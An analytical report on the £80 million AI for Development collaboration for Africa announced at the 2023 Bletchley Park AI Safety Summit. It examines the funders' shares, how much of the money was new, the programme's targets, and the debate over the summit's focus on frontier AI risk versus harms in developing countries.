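# The £80 million AI for Development collaboration announced at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

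## What was announced, and what had been said at the UN first?

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government announced an £80 million collaboration to support work on artificial intelligence (AI) in Africa. Its partners were Canada, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, the United States and unspecified "partners in Africa". The government's press release, *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023), sets out the terms and gives the UK's contribution as £38 million.

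The £80 million is the total that several funders, including the Gates Foundation, had committed. The British share of £38 million was for AI for Development (AI4D), a programme that began in April 2024. The government set numerical goals only for AI4D, and they do not bind the other funders.

### The institutions and an earlier programme

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) is Britain's foreign ministry and runs most of the country's overseas aid. Its partner in AI4D is the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries. The FCDO provides most of the programme's money, and IDRC manages the grants.

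Other parts of the British government organised the summit, and for a different purpose. Britain invited around 100 participants from governments, companies, universities and civil society to discuss "frontier AI". The UK government's public introduction, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines the term as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". On the day of the aid announcement, the countries attending agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) presents the declaration as a shared recognition of AI's opportunities and risks and of the need to work together on frontier AI safety.

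IDRC had by then been paying for AI research in Africa for almost three years. In 2018, according to the programme's own timeline on the website of AI4D, it published a white paper with a research agenda for ethical and inclusive AI in the Global South. In 2020 it joined the Swedish aid agency, Sida, in launching AI4D Africa, with CAD20 million between them. (IDRC first described this as a four-year partnership, in IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research*, and later as a five-year one.)

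According to IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*, AI4D Africa supported three policy research hubs (one working in French and two in English), three laboratories at public universities, and nearly 100 locally led innovations. In its 2021 call for applicants, AI4D offered CAD1 million per laboratory over three years to public universities in the poorer countries of sub-Saharan Africa. It set aside another CAD3.1 million for an institution to run a scholarship scheme.

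The innovations were often quite small. FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), the department's first annual review of the later programme, describes a chatbot that the University of Embu in Kenya built to encourage young people to take HIV tests. It converses in English, Swahili and Sheng, a Kenyan slang, and some 500 pupils and students had used it. The November promises built on laboratories, policy work and support for innovators that had all existed, on a smaller budget, before Britain joined.

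### A week at the United Nations

The first public mention of the British programme came in New York, six weeks before the summit, during the UN General Assembly's annual high-level week. Much of the discussion that week was about the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 goals on poverty, health, education and other matters that UN members had agreed in 2015 and aimed to meet by 2030. In a press release of 17 September 2023, *UK to announce action to help achieve the UN’s Sustainable Development Goals*, the UK government announced that James Cleverly, the Foreign Secretary, would co-convene an event on AI the next day and that Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, would address the Assembly at the end of the week.

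The Foreign Office published its plan on 18 September in a press release that UKPOL (2023) republished in full. Britain would launch AI for Development with IDRC to build AI skills, innovation and computing power in developing countries, starting in Africa. Cleverly would also call on other countries to coordinate their efforts there. Julie Delahanty, IDRC's president, said the programme would build on existing partnerships and address poverty, food systems, climate change and education "while also mitigating risks". The Foreign Office gave no budget, named no African country and set no targets.

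The announcement at the UN said the programme would launch "around" the November summit, which Cleverly called "key" to sharing the benefits of AI across the world. Computer Weekly's *UK wants international collaboration on AI for development* reported the next day that the launch would take place at the summit itself. The government had therefore linked its aid programme to the summit well before it had a figure to announce there.

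Cleverly made the announcement alongside a ministerial event at the New York Public Library, chaired by Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State. Japan, Kenya, Morocco, Singapore, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States convened the event, according to the US State Department's *Artificial Intelligence for Accelerating Progress on the Sustainable Development Goals* (2023). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation sent people to demonstrate uses of AI in health, farming, education and energy. Blinken justified the event by saying that, halfway to 2030, the world was on course to meet only 12 per cent of the Sustainable Development Goals, while experts thought AI could help with nearly 80 per cent. His remarks appear in The Guardian Nigeria's *United States decries downturn in SDGs performance, advocates AI*. Participants accepted that fast progress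 in AI could leave developing countries behind, and that careless design could entrench bias and deepen inequality.

Several of the hosts committed money. Blinken offered $15 million, subject to working with Congress, for the responsible use and governance of AI worldwide. Spain listed funds and programmes worth billions of euros, most of them for its own technology sector. The US State Department recorded a single commitment from Britain, £1.07 million for the Complex Risk Analytics Fund, which uses AI to help governments and aid organisations predict conflicts and humanitarian crises. The department's list does not include AI for Development, most likely because it covered sums and firm undertakings, and the programme did not yet have a funding figure.

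Britain's two announcements that day are easy to confuse. One was a contribution of about £1 million to a crisis fund that works with the UN and that Germany, the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and the European Commission were already paying into. The Council on Geostrategy's *AI and international development*, an article published the following month that found the plan promising, wrongly described this as a £1 million fund that Britain had announced. The government did not mention the fund when it listed the terms of the £80 million collaboration in November.

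Dowden addressed the General Assembly on 22 September, focusing on the risks of frontier AI rather than on development. *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly* (Dowden, 2023) traced the main risks to "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". He said the summit would look at the most serious of them: damage to biosecurity, help for people who carry out cyber attacks, and the loss of human control over the machines. He answered anyone who thought this sensational by quoting the statement by hundreds of AI experts that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

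Dowden's speech did mention poorer countries. He said that AI could raise crop yields and "empower millions of people in every part of our planet", and he asked governments to give opportunities and risks equal attention. But he did not mention AI for Development, which his colleague had announced in the same city four days earlier. Britain had presented AI to the UN that week both as a tool for catching up on development and as a possible danger to humanity, but through different ministers at separate events; at Bletchley Park it would make both cases on the same day.

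### The press release of 1 November

The government gave the British programme, AI4D, five goals:

1. bring the benefits of AI to 700 million people, the speakers of 46 African languages;
2. make five or more African countries globally influential in the worldwide conversation on AI, including on its use for the Sustainable Development Goals;
3. create or scale up at least eight responsible AI research laboratories at African universities;
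4. help at least ten countries create sound regulatory frameworks for responsible, equitable and safe AI;
5. work with the private sector to lower the barriers that face African AI innovators.

Four of the five goals contain a number, but the list is less exact than it looks. An outsider could check the laboratory goal most easily, by counting, but existing laboratories could also count towards it. AI4D Africa had already founded three, and each could qualify once the new programme expanded it. If all three did, the target called for only five new ones, though no source makes this calculation.

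Regulatory frameworks can also be counted, up to a point, because a country either adopts a law or national strategy or does not. Whether the result is "sound" is a matter of judgement, and so is how much AI4D "helped", since a government drafting an AI strategy takes advice from many sources. The FCDO's indicators instead count new policies and regulations that draw on evidence from the programme, and countries whose score improves on the Global Index on Responsible AI, an international comparison that IDRC helped to develop. Neither indicator measures whether ten countries have frameworks, because one country can produce several policies and a score can rise for reasons unrelated to the programme.

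The largest number on the list, 700 million, is the least useful because it counts everyone who speaks the 46 languages, not the people the programme undertook to reach. The government also did not define what "unlocking the benefits" for them would mean. A research group might publish a good collection of recordings in one of these languages, and a company might train a speech recogniser on it, but most speakers might still never own a phone that runs it. Each of those steps has some value, and each would give a different count. The FCDO's indicators cover the datasets that grantees produce, how often people download them, and the beneficiaries of particular innovations, but not the number of speakers reached.

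There is no accepted measure of global influence, and the government named neither the five countries that were to become influential nor the forum where they would have influence. The FCDO's closest indicator counts how often others sought out African institutions for their expertise, but this covers institutions rather than states. The government also gave no figure for lowering barriers for innovators. The FCDO tracks how much further funding its innovators attract, which is a reasonable proxy for one barrier, the lack of capital, but a poor one for the rest.

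The government also attached no deadline to the five goals. The only period in the press release, five years, belongs to the wider collaboration, for which it listed four actions. The partners would:

- fund postgraduate training and fellowships in AI at African universities;
- invest in innovators who build models on data that represents the continent accurately, with African skills and computing power;
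- foster responsible governance of AI, so that countries could limit its risks and adapt their economies to it;
- help sub-Saharan countries gain a bigger voice in how the world uses AI for the Sustainable Development Goals.

These goals are much the same as the British ones, but without the numbers. The government did not say which funder would do what. A reader in 2023 could therefore hold Britain to its goal of eight laboratories, but could hold the collaboration as a whole to little more than a funding total and a general direction.

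One sentence near the end of the press release sets out plans for Nigeria and Kenya. The programme would invest in postgraduate research skills and inclusive, locally focused datasets in Nigeria, and would support innovation and help successful projects grow in Kenya. The government announced no specific funding for either plan. Ministers from both countries gave statements of support, as did Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, although the press release contains no specific plan for Rwanda. Ingabire gave the clearest account of what an African government might want from the arrangement, which is for African countries to become "producers, not just consumers" of AI.

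### Responsible AI and frontier AI safety

The government promised "safe and responsible AI projects". The two adjectives come from different traditions, although it would have been natural to treat them as synonyms at a summit on safety. *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* (2023), the announcement by the Canadian funder IDRC, defined responsible AI as the practice of designing, developing and deploying systems that are "ethical, inclusive and sustainable". IDRC has changed the wording on its current programme page to "safe, inclusive, rights-based and sustainable". Safety is now one of four qualities that apply to any AI system, including small ones such as a chatbot with 500 users.

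The summit's organisers started from a definition of AI safety that was nearly as broad, the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, but narrowed the agenda to two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as using a new model to help prepare a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems whose aims do not match those of their builders. The UK government left bias, discrimination, misinformation and mass automation to other international bodies and national lawmakers.

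IDRC sees a speech recogniser that works well in English but badly in Hausa as a central failure, because the tool shuts people out. That failure threatens no catastrophe and may have nothing to do with frontier models, so it fell outside the summit's main business. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would fall within that business, even if it worked well in all 46 languages.

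The two aims partly overlap, since a country with a competent AI regulator can better protect itself against either sort of harm. AI4D also moved closer to the summit's subject with an African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace, which the UK government (2025) announced two years after the summit. In November 2023, though, the British programme mostly offered responsible AI in IDRC's sense, meaning skills, data, languages, and a say in the rules.

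### From September to November

The core of the plan did not change over the six weeks. Africa was still the priority, IDRC was still the partner, and the plan still covered skills, innovation and computing power. Regulation was new. In September the Foreign Office wrote about skills and innovation, and the only mention of risk was a phrase from IDRC's president. By November, one of the five goals was to help ten countries with regulatory frameworks, and governance was one of the wider collaboration's four actions. No source explains the addition, but it suited a summit on AI safety.

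Cleverly had asked other funders to coordinate, and in November the Gates Foundation and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) also joined Britain and Canada as partners. Google and Microsoft made supportive statements but gave no figures. Microsoft pointed to its Digital Development Program, which it had announced at the New York event in September.

Within six weeks, the programme went from having no budget to having £38 million, as part of an £80 million collaboration. The government did not say in its press release how the other partners would divide the rest, or how much of it they had already promised elsewhere.

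## How was the £80 million divided, and how much of it was new?

Newspapers published the other partners' shares on the same day as the press release. *UK pledges £38 million for AI projects including labs in Africa* (Lloyd, 2023) reported that IDRC had committed £20.5 million and the Gates Foundation £24.7 million. With Britain's £38 million, the pledges total £83.2 million, a figure that none of the funders published. The government rounded it to £80 million, or $100 million, and IDRC gave it as CAD130 million.

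The totals in the three currencies do not quite agree. At the market rate of early November 2023, about CAD1.68 to the pound, £80 million was worth about CAD134 million and £83.2 million about CAD140 million. No source states these conversions or the later ones from Canadian dollars to pounds. Nyasa Times' *UK unifies the globe to accelerate AI development in world’s poorest countries*, which is based on a Foreign Office statement, gives the pledges as US$48 million, US$25 million and US$30 million, a total of US$103 million. The conversion rate was about US$1.26 to the pound for the British money and about US$1.22 for the rest. Rounding and exchange rates from different days would explain these differences.

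It is unclear what the United States contributed. The government listed it among those "helping to fund" the £80 million, but the three published pledges exceed that total without any American money. Lloyd described a collaboration between only Britain, Canada and the Gates Foundation. In the press release, Christopher Burns, USAID's chief digital development officer, said donors had "a moral obligation" to see that AI was designed and used responsibly, and that the agency "looks forward to working alongside our partners", but he mentioned no sum or project. No source connects the $15 million that Blinken had offered in New York with the collaboration.

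Some American money did arrive later. AI4D says USAID supported the 2024 launch of the Global Index on Responsible AI, and the FCDO credits the agency with co-funding a computing project. Neither gives an amount. The FCDO told the press that Google and Microsoft would "co-ordinate" with the funders on a shared vision, which the companies could do without contributing money.

### The Gates Foundation's $30 million

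The Gates Foundation had announced its share three weeks before the summit, on 10 October 2023, at the annual meeting in Dakar of its Grand Challenges programme, which funds research on global health and development. It said it was investing $30 million in a new AI platform in Africa that would give African scientists and innovators technical and operational help to turn promising ideas into scalable health and development products (Gates Foundation, 2023). At the same meeting, the foundation and its partners opened a separate call for proposals, worth up to $5.5 million, for AI tools to help front-line health workers and policymakers in poorer countries.

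Bill Gates had spoken about AI in Dakar the day before, but the prepared text of his speech, Gates (2023), in *Grand Challenges Annual Meeting 2023*, has no figure for the platform, so the $30 million dates from 10 October. The large new sum in the speech was $40 million for making mRNA vaccines. On AI, he pointed to grants the foundation had recently given to 50 innovators in low- and middle-income countries.

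Nyasa Times identifies the foundation's £24.7 million, counted at Bletchley Park, as the $30 million announced in Dakar. The amounts match, since $30 million was worth about £24.7 million that autumn. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, nevertheless referred in the British press release to "the commitments announced today".

The pledge was still real, since the foundation had decided on it that same autumn, and a fund that joins a larger effort can reasonably count towards it. But African researchers could already expect the $30 million before the summit, and the government's press release did not mention the earlier announcement.

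It is also unclear how separate the foundation's money has remained from Britain's. The FCDO's 2025 review of AI4D records an £8 million joint investment with the foundation in a hub for African languages, but does not give each side's share or show whether the foundation's share came from the $30 million.

### IDRC's £20.5 million

IDRC did not mention the £20.5 million in its own announcement. It wrote that its partnership with the FCDO was worth "nearly CAD70 million", that it was contributing CAD11.2 million of this (about £6.7 million), and that the contribution brought its overall funding for AI in the Global South to more than CAD45 million (about £27 million). The £20.5 million announced in Britain is about three times IDRC's contribution to the partnership and well below its overall funding.

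The £20.5 million is, however, very close to the difference between CAD45 million and CAD11.2 million. That difference is CAD33.8 million, which is about £20.1 million, or just under £21 million at the rate implied by IDRC's own total of CAD130 million for £80 million. The £20.5 million could therefore consist entirely of what IDRC had committed to AI before the new partnership existed.

That reading is probably wrong, because it would mean that IDRC's newest money was left out of the total meant to publicise it. More likely, the £20.5 million combined the new £6.7 million with nearly £14 million from programmes that were already running. On either reading, at least two-thirds of IDRC's share was older money.

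There were certainly programmes to draw on. AI4D's website describes the partnership with Britain as one that "consolidates and expands" four earlier undertakings:

- AI4D Africa, to which IDRC and Sida had given CAD20 million in 2020;
- AI for Global Health, a CAD15 million programme that IDRC launched in 2022;
- the Global Index on Responsible AI, a CAD3 million project with Canada's foreign ministry;
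- the Feminist AI Network, for which the site gives no sum.

The three published sums total CAD38 million, though part of that came from Sida and some may have come from the Canadian ministry. AI for Global Health alone would cover well over half of the gap between IDRC's new contribution and the £20.5 million. IDRC lists the health programme, the index and the feminist network as work in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. If it counted them toward the £80 million for Africa, some of that money was paying for projects elsewhere, and the phrase "on the continent" in the British press release was not entirely accurate.

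All this is inferred by subtraction, because IDRC has published no breakdown of the £20.5 million. The two sums could match by accident, especially since one is given only as "more than" CAD45 million. IDRC may also have had further new spending in mind outside its partnership with the FCDO, though no such plan appears in its announcement. Money committed in 2022 may still have been unspent in November 2023, in which case it could properly count towards work over the next five years, though it would not have been new.

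Nyasa Times contradicts the whole argument. It reports that Canada contributed the £20.5 million to AI4D itself, alongside Britain's £38 million. (Mlanjira's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development in world's poorest countries* has the same wording, so the two articles count as one source.) AI4D would then have started with £58.5 million, or about CAD98 million, far more than the "nearly CAD70 million" that IDRC announced. The FCDO's review shows that IDRC's figure is almost certainly right. It gives a total of £63.6 million for the whole programme, of which £53 million is British, leaving £10.6 million for IDRC even after a later increase.

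### Britain's £38 million and the later £53 million

The British pledge was new in the sense that the programme had no published budget before 1 November, but it is difficult to find all £38 million in AI4D's accounts.

At the exchange rate of the day, £38 million was worth about CAD64 million. Adding IDRC's CAD11.2 million gives about CAD75 million for the partnership, but every Canadian source gives a lower figure. IDRC said nearly CAD70 million, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) later said CAD67 million. AI4D's website lists "£38 million GBP / $68 million CAD" as if the two amounts were equal, which would require a rate of almost CAD1.80 to the pound. The first figure is probably the British pledge and the second the whole partnership, including Canada's share.

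Subtracting IDRC's contribution from the Canadian prime minister's total leaves CAD55.8 million, or about £33 million, for Britain. The FCDO's later approved budget of £53 million also comes to £33 million without the £20 million for expanding AI4D into Asia. Britain announced that expansion in June 2024 at the G7 summit in Apulia, Italy. The UK government press release *Funding commitments show UK as force for global good* (2024) described it as building on the £38 million that Britain was "already investing in Africa". Those two sums total £58 million, £5 million more than the approved budget.

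So about £5 million of the pledge is missing from the programme's budget, and no source explains why. IDRC's lower figure dates from the time of the summit, so the gap seems to have been there from the beginning, rather than resulting from a cut before the programme started in April 2024. The FCDO may have counted some of its own work, outside the partnership with IDRC, towards the £38 million.

All of the £20 million for Asia came from Britain. AI4D's website presents it as a joint sum from Britain and Canada, but IDRC's *Combatting inequality with safe, responsible AI in the Indo-Pacific region* lists CAD34.7 million from Britain, which is the £20 million, and another CAD6.9 million from IDRC. IDRC's two contributions therefore total CAD18.1 million, which at the exchange rates of the two announcements is almost exactly the £10.6 million implied by the FCDO's review. IDRC rounded the enlarged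 programme to CAD100 million, but the Canadian prime minister's figure of CAD108 million is better because it is the sum of the parts.

The two funders also changed how they split costs. Projects in the original programme could need financial approval from both. For Asia, each funder pays the whole of certain budget lines so that projects do not need two approvals.

AI4D grew by more than half in the expansion, but the extra money was for another continent. The original partnership, at CAD67 million, was worth about £40 million, or half of the £80 million collaboration. Nothing published since then shows an increase for Africa. Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, still gave the budget as £53 million and £63.6 million in September 2026.

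The wider collaboration's later totals also do not show how its funding has changed. The AI4D Funders Collaborative, through which the FCDO, IDRC, the Gates Foundation and other funders coordinate their spending, gives its current commitment as "$100M USD+", which is the 2023 figure with a plus sign added. Its members now include Germany's development ministry, Japan's aid agency and the philanthropic organisation Community Jameel, and Britain and IDRC added about £24 million between them in 2024, but the group does not say how much any member has contributed.

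### New programmes and new aid

The £20 million for Asia almost certainly came from Britain's existing aid budget rather than adding to it. The government classed the money as official development assistance, the standard international measure of aid. It announced the £20 million in a package that "could exceed £100m", most of it for energy and infrastructure in Africa, but did not say that the aid budget would rise to pay for the package. Britain was then setting its aid at 0.5 per cent of national income, and under such a rule a new programme normally takes money that another aid project would have had. The same reasoning applies to the £38 million, for which the government did not announce any increase in aid either.

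Nobody outside the FCDO can check which projects AI4D displaced. Vota went through the department's aid allocations for the three years from 2026 and found one line for digital work, £70 million for a directorate called Global Tech. He could not establish whether AI4D's money comes from that line or from one of the research budgets. If it comes from the Global Tech line, he estimated, AI4D would take up roughly half of it, leaving little for Britain's other promises on digital development. By then the government had decided to cut aid to 0.3 per cent of national income, so competition for funding is stronger than it was in 2023.

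Canada's prime minister presented IDRC's CAD6.9 million for Asia as the smallest item in a CAD686.9 million package, but did not say whether IDRC would receive it on top of its usual funding.

The funders announced an estimated £44.7 million for the first time on 1 November 2023, a little over half of the £83.2 million. This includes Britain's £38 million and IDRC's contribution of about £6.7 million to the partnership. If only the £33 million of British money that can be traced to AI4D is counted, the estimate falls to about £40 million.

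| Funder | Sum announced | Earlier announcement | Known to be new on 1 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £38 million | The programme, on 18 September 2023, without a budget | The £38 million figure, of which about £33 million is traceable to AI4D; no sign of a larger aid budget |
| IDRC | £20.5 million | AI programmes launched from 2020 to 2022, probably counted in part | CAD11.2 million (about £6.7 million) |
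| Gates Foundation | £24.7 million | $30 million, in Dakar on 10 October 2023 | None |
| United States | No sum | None linked to the collaboration | None |
| Google and Microsoft | No sum | None linked to the collaboration | None |

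## Why was a development package announced at a safety summit?

The official answer comes from the summit's own agenda. On 4 September 2023 the UK government published five objectives for the event, and four of them concerned the risks of frontier AI:

- a shared understanding of those risks and of the need for action;
- a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety;
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
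- areas for joint safety research, such as testing what models can do and developing standards.

The summit's fifth objective was to show how developing AI safely would "enable AI to be used for good globally". The UK government placed the £80 million collaboration under this objective in the Chair's Summary, issued at the end of the meeting, and again a week later in a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

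In that statement, dated 9 November, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed the collaboration last among several spending announcements. The earlier items were £100 million for AI in the life sciences, a £32 million philanthropic partnership for UK Biobank and £118 million for AI skills, all British projects. The department did not tell MPs that Britain was paying less than half of the £80 million.

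According to the Chair's Summary, many participants argued that AI must be accessible if it is to be inclusive. They said developing countries may have little access to the "technology stack" needed to design and develop AI, but its use will still affect them heavily. The government presented the collaboration as one response to these concerns, and participants mentioned it alongside the UN's AI for Good platform as work to build on. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories also welcome policies that help developing countries build AI capacity.

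This is a sound argument for spending money on AI in Africa, but a weaker one for announcing it at Bletchley Park. The fifth objective rests on the claim that safe development makes the good uses possible, which the collaboration does little to demonstrate. A university laboratory in Nairobi needs students, data and computing power whether or not American companies let governments test their models before release. In September the government had given medical technology and safer transport as examples of AI for the public good, and had not mentioned aid. The objective was broad enough to include a programme that the Foreign Office made public two weeks later.

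Development was also a minor part of the programme. In the UK government's published schedule, the first day's panel on "AI for good" was about education. On the second day, Cleverly, whose department was paying for AI4D, co-chaired a session where participants discussed how AI could help with poverty, humanitarian crises and the Sustainable Development Goals, according to the government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summary of that day's roundtables.

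### Publicity and diplomacy

The government probably chose the summit for its visibility. Computer Weekly reported that the government had planned since September to launch AI4D there. The programme's own timetable did not require a launch on 1 November, since the programme did not start until 15 April 2024, five and a half months later. In its 2025 review, the FCDO listed joint announcements at "high visibility events", including a G7 summit and the 2025 AI summit in France, among the achievements of the AI4D Funders Collaborative.

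The government presumably gathered several commitments, including one the Gates Foundation had already made public, into one announcement because journalists and ministers from many countries would be watching, though no minister gave this as the reason. Others used the summit in the same way. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reports that the US commerce secretary announced an American AI safety institute in her opening remarks, and that two computer companies announced British-funded supercomputers halfway through the event.

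A diplomatic motive is also plausible, though the evidence for it is weaker. Tech Monitor reported that Britain's event at the UN in September was partly meant to "convince leading AI nations to attend the Bletchley Summit". If so, officials used a development event to recruit for the safety summit. But they hoped to persuade leading AI nations, which did not need aid, and the report does not suggest that Britain was using AI4D to attract African governments.

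It is easier to document why Britain might have wanted those governments there. *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a post by Sumaya Nur Adan that the research organisation GovAI published before the summit, begins with the arguments for keeping such meetings small. Fewer parties reach agreement faster. Only a handful of countries produce the most advanced AI, so agreement among them might remove most of the risk. Their rules may also spread later, as the European Union's data protection law did.

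Adan thought policymakers gave too little weight to the arguments for including more countries. AI capabilities spread as they become cheaper, and for some risks a single country outside the rules can make them ineffective, for example by failing to stop the publication of software that helps design biological weapons. Countries left out at the start may distrust what the others agree, or join a rival coalition. They also have expertise that the leading countries lack, and the results will affect them. She added that early agreements could put poorer countries off if they stressed dangers, such as the spread of technology, whose prevention seems to conflict with economic development.

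That last point is the best reason for announcing aid at a safety summit. A government is more likely to support limits on a technology if the countries proposing them are also helping it use the technology. But Adan did not discuss the aid programme, and no British document describes it as part of such an exchange.

China was also inviting developing countries to take part in AI governance. Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at Cambridge, pointed out in the week of the summit that the BRICS group of emerging economies had set up a study group on AI in August, and that China had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October that encouraged developing countries to participate. At Bletchley Park, the Chinese vice minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, called for developing countries to have more representation and voice in AI governance. Britain therefore had a reason to announce something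 for Africa at the summit, whether or not China influenced its choice of date.

The programme would have been a weak reason to attend. IDRC pays AI4D's grants largely to universities and research organisations, so a minister who came to Bletchley Park could not expect funding for their ministry.

### Who came from Africa

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries among the 28 that, along with the European Union, signed the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers from the same three countries gave the statements of support in the press release on the £80 million collaboration.

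Britain's stated criterion for invitations explains the overlap as well as a bargain would. The UK government had said it would invite a small number of countries and organisations "who have already done thinking in this area". All three countries ranked among the ten African governments most ready for AI, according to Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'*. Rwanda had adopted a national AI policy in April 2023 and earmarked about $76.5 million for it over five years, well above the roughly $48 million that Britain pledged for the whole of Africa. Nigeria had just opened a grant scheme for 45 start-ups and researchers. Kenya had no AI strategy yet and relied on existing laws, such as its Data Protection Act of 2019. The three countries suited both an aid programme and a summit, so Britain could have chosen them separately for each.

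Few other Africans represented institutions at the meeting. The UK government's published list of participants has the African Commission on Human and People's Rights and Rise Networks, an organisation from Lagos. It includes more than 40 academic and civil society bodies but no African university, although African university laboratories were central to the aid package. No one from an African government or organisation chaired any of the 11 roundtables for which the government published summaries.

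The preparations had a similar slant. The UK government said it had consulted other countries and international organisations, but it designed its 24 public and professional events to hear the widest range of "domestic voices".

*Of Guardrails, Sandboxes & Human Centred Artificial Intelligence* (Akerele-Ogunsiji, 2024), Rise Networks' reflections on the summit, defines AI safety as the methods for managing the risks and vulnerabilities that come with the "utilization" of AI. This definition starts with how people use a system, whereas the summit started with what the most capable models might be able to do.

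### The dispute over the summit's scope

Critics in Britain and elsewhere had been making much the same point. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and human rights groups, sent Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". They wrote that it had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They also described it as a "closed-door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks, according to one signatory, the international union federation UNI Global Union. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and society at University College London, suggested other priorities, including labour rights, privacy and election misinformation (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*).

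Lehuedé argued that AI depends on labour and natural resources from around the world, and that the people who supply them are already being harmed. Kenyan workers had labelled training data, some of it distressing, for less than two dollars an hour. Residents of Cerrillos, a working-class district of Santiago, were fighting a Google data centre that they expected to use 169 litres of water a second during a severe drought. Neither case fitted the summit's two categories of risk, which were the misuse of frontier models and the loss of control over them.

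The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued more generally that risk does not simply grow with a system's technical capabilities, because much depends on where people deploy it. A system far behind the frontier can do unexpected harm in a new setting, especially if nobody has tested it there or consulted the people affected. If that is right, the organisers were wrong to define the summit's subject by technical capability.

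The government never denied that such harms were real. It left them to bodies such as the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe so that a short meeting could concentrate on what those bodies had neglected. This is a fair defence of a narrow agenda. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, credited the British with keeping the subject precise while including countries from every region and income group. The defence is less convincing for countries with little say in the OECD or the G7, since the government was leaving their concerns to groups that most of them do not belong to.

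The summit was also broader than its critics had predicted. Lehuedé had expected it to address only misuse and loss of control. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summary of the first day reports that one roundtable considered whether AI would worsen global inequalities, that another made partnerships to narrow those inequalities one of three priorities for the following year, and that a group of scientists called for "geographical and linguistic inclusion". The roundtable summaries do not mention data workers' pay or data centres' water use.

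The government apparently saw the £80 million package as a remedy for unequal access to AI, which was not these critics' main complaint. The package cannot have been a response to the open letter, because the plan to launch AI4D at the summit was six weeks older. Ministers could have heard similar complaints earlier, since the technology secretary met civil society groups at the end of August. But when the government addressed present-day harms in the Chair's Summary, it cited a Council of Europe treaty and the G7's work on disinformation. It mentioned AI for Development in a separate passage on inequality between countries.

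*The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart*, a Chatham House comment published in May 2024, welcomed Britain's decision to combine its work on safety with a concern for poorer countries, and praised the plan for African university laboratories. It also called for Britain to go further, from consulting local organisations to "digital self-determination", giving people more control over how others develop and use technology and data.

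Chatham House valued local capacity chiefly as a counterbalance to large technology companies. It cited Rwanda as a warning. In 2020 Rwanda gave Babylon, a British company, a ten-year role in delivering much of its primary health care, and some of those services suffered after Babylon ran into financial trouble in 2023. Chatham House also thought the British strategy should cover more fully the exploitation of low-paid workers who screen offensive material to make AI products "safer", one of the harms that critics said the summit had left out.

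### Aid and control of the agenda

Money for laboratories, datasets and scholarships can help with the complaint about access, but not the complaint about who sets the agenda, because it gives a country no say in which dangers governments will study, test for and regulate. In November 2023 the UK government promised African countries influence, but no role in setting AI safety priorities. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Rwanda was the only African government on the participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

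Liz Orembo, of the think tank Research ICT Africa, thinks, however, that taking part in the discussions is not enough. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, written in July 2026 after the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, she distinguishes "model risks", such as a system's ability to deceive people or assist a biological attack, from "deployment risks", which arise when institutions put a system to use. She accepts that model risks deserve serious attention, but argues that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in a country where nobody tested it in the local language, or where people have no court or regulator to appeal to. One of her examples, from a UN scientific panel, is of machine translations that rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

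Orembo argues that the gap exists because countries that cannot test imported systems must rely on evidence gathered elsewhere. She proposes that African institutions produce their own evidence, perhaps through a regional safety institute under the African Union. By this reasoning, a programme that trains researchers and builds datasets in African languages does more for Africa's influence over the safety agenda than another invitation would, even if its funders had a different purpose. For example, a laboratory could show the people who design safety tests how a medical chatbot fails in Hausa.

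Research skills do not give countries access to frontier models. Government safety institutes test these models before release under voluntary arrangements with the companies, and very few countries in the Global South belong to the institutes' network. Kenya does, though Orembo says it still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems. The 2023 aid package included no access to the models and no money specifically for testing. IDRC describes the African safety hub that AI4D added in 2025 as a way to get African priorities into global safety debates, which suggests that the funders also came to see the omission.

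The summits have since moved towards the subject of the fifth objective. For the 2026 summit in India, the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* promised to make the case for AI's benefits "in every corner of the world", with growth and public services as the main themes. This gives development a larger place in the meetings but does not change what the safety institutes test. Their work still centred on weapons, cyberattacks, deception and autonomous behaviour when Orembo wrote that July.

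## What have the promises produced?

IDRC awards the FCDO's money, along with its own, as grants to universities, "policy hubs" that advise governments, and networks of innovators. Some networks pass part of their grants on to smaller projects in their regions. In the first year, 86 per cent of British money went on research and dissemination, most of it as grants, according to the FCDO's annual review of April 2025. The rest covered IDRC's staff, travel and indirect costs.

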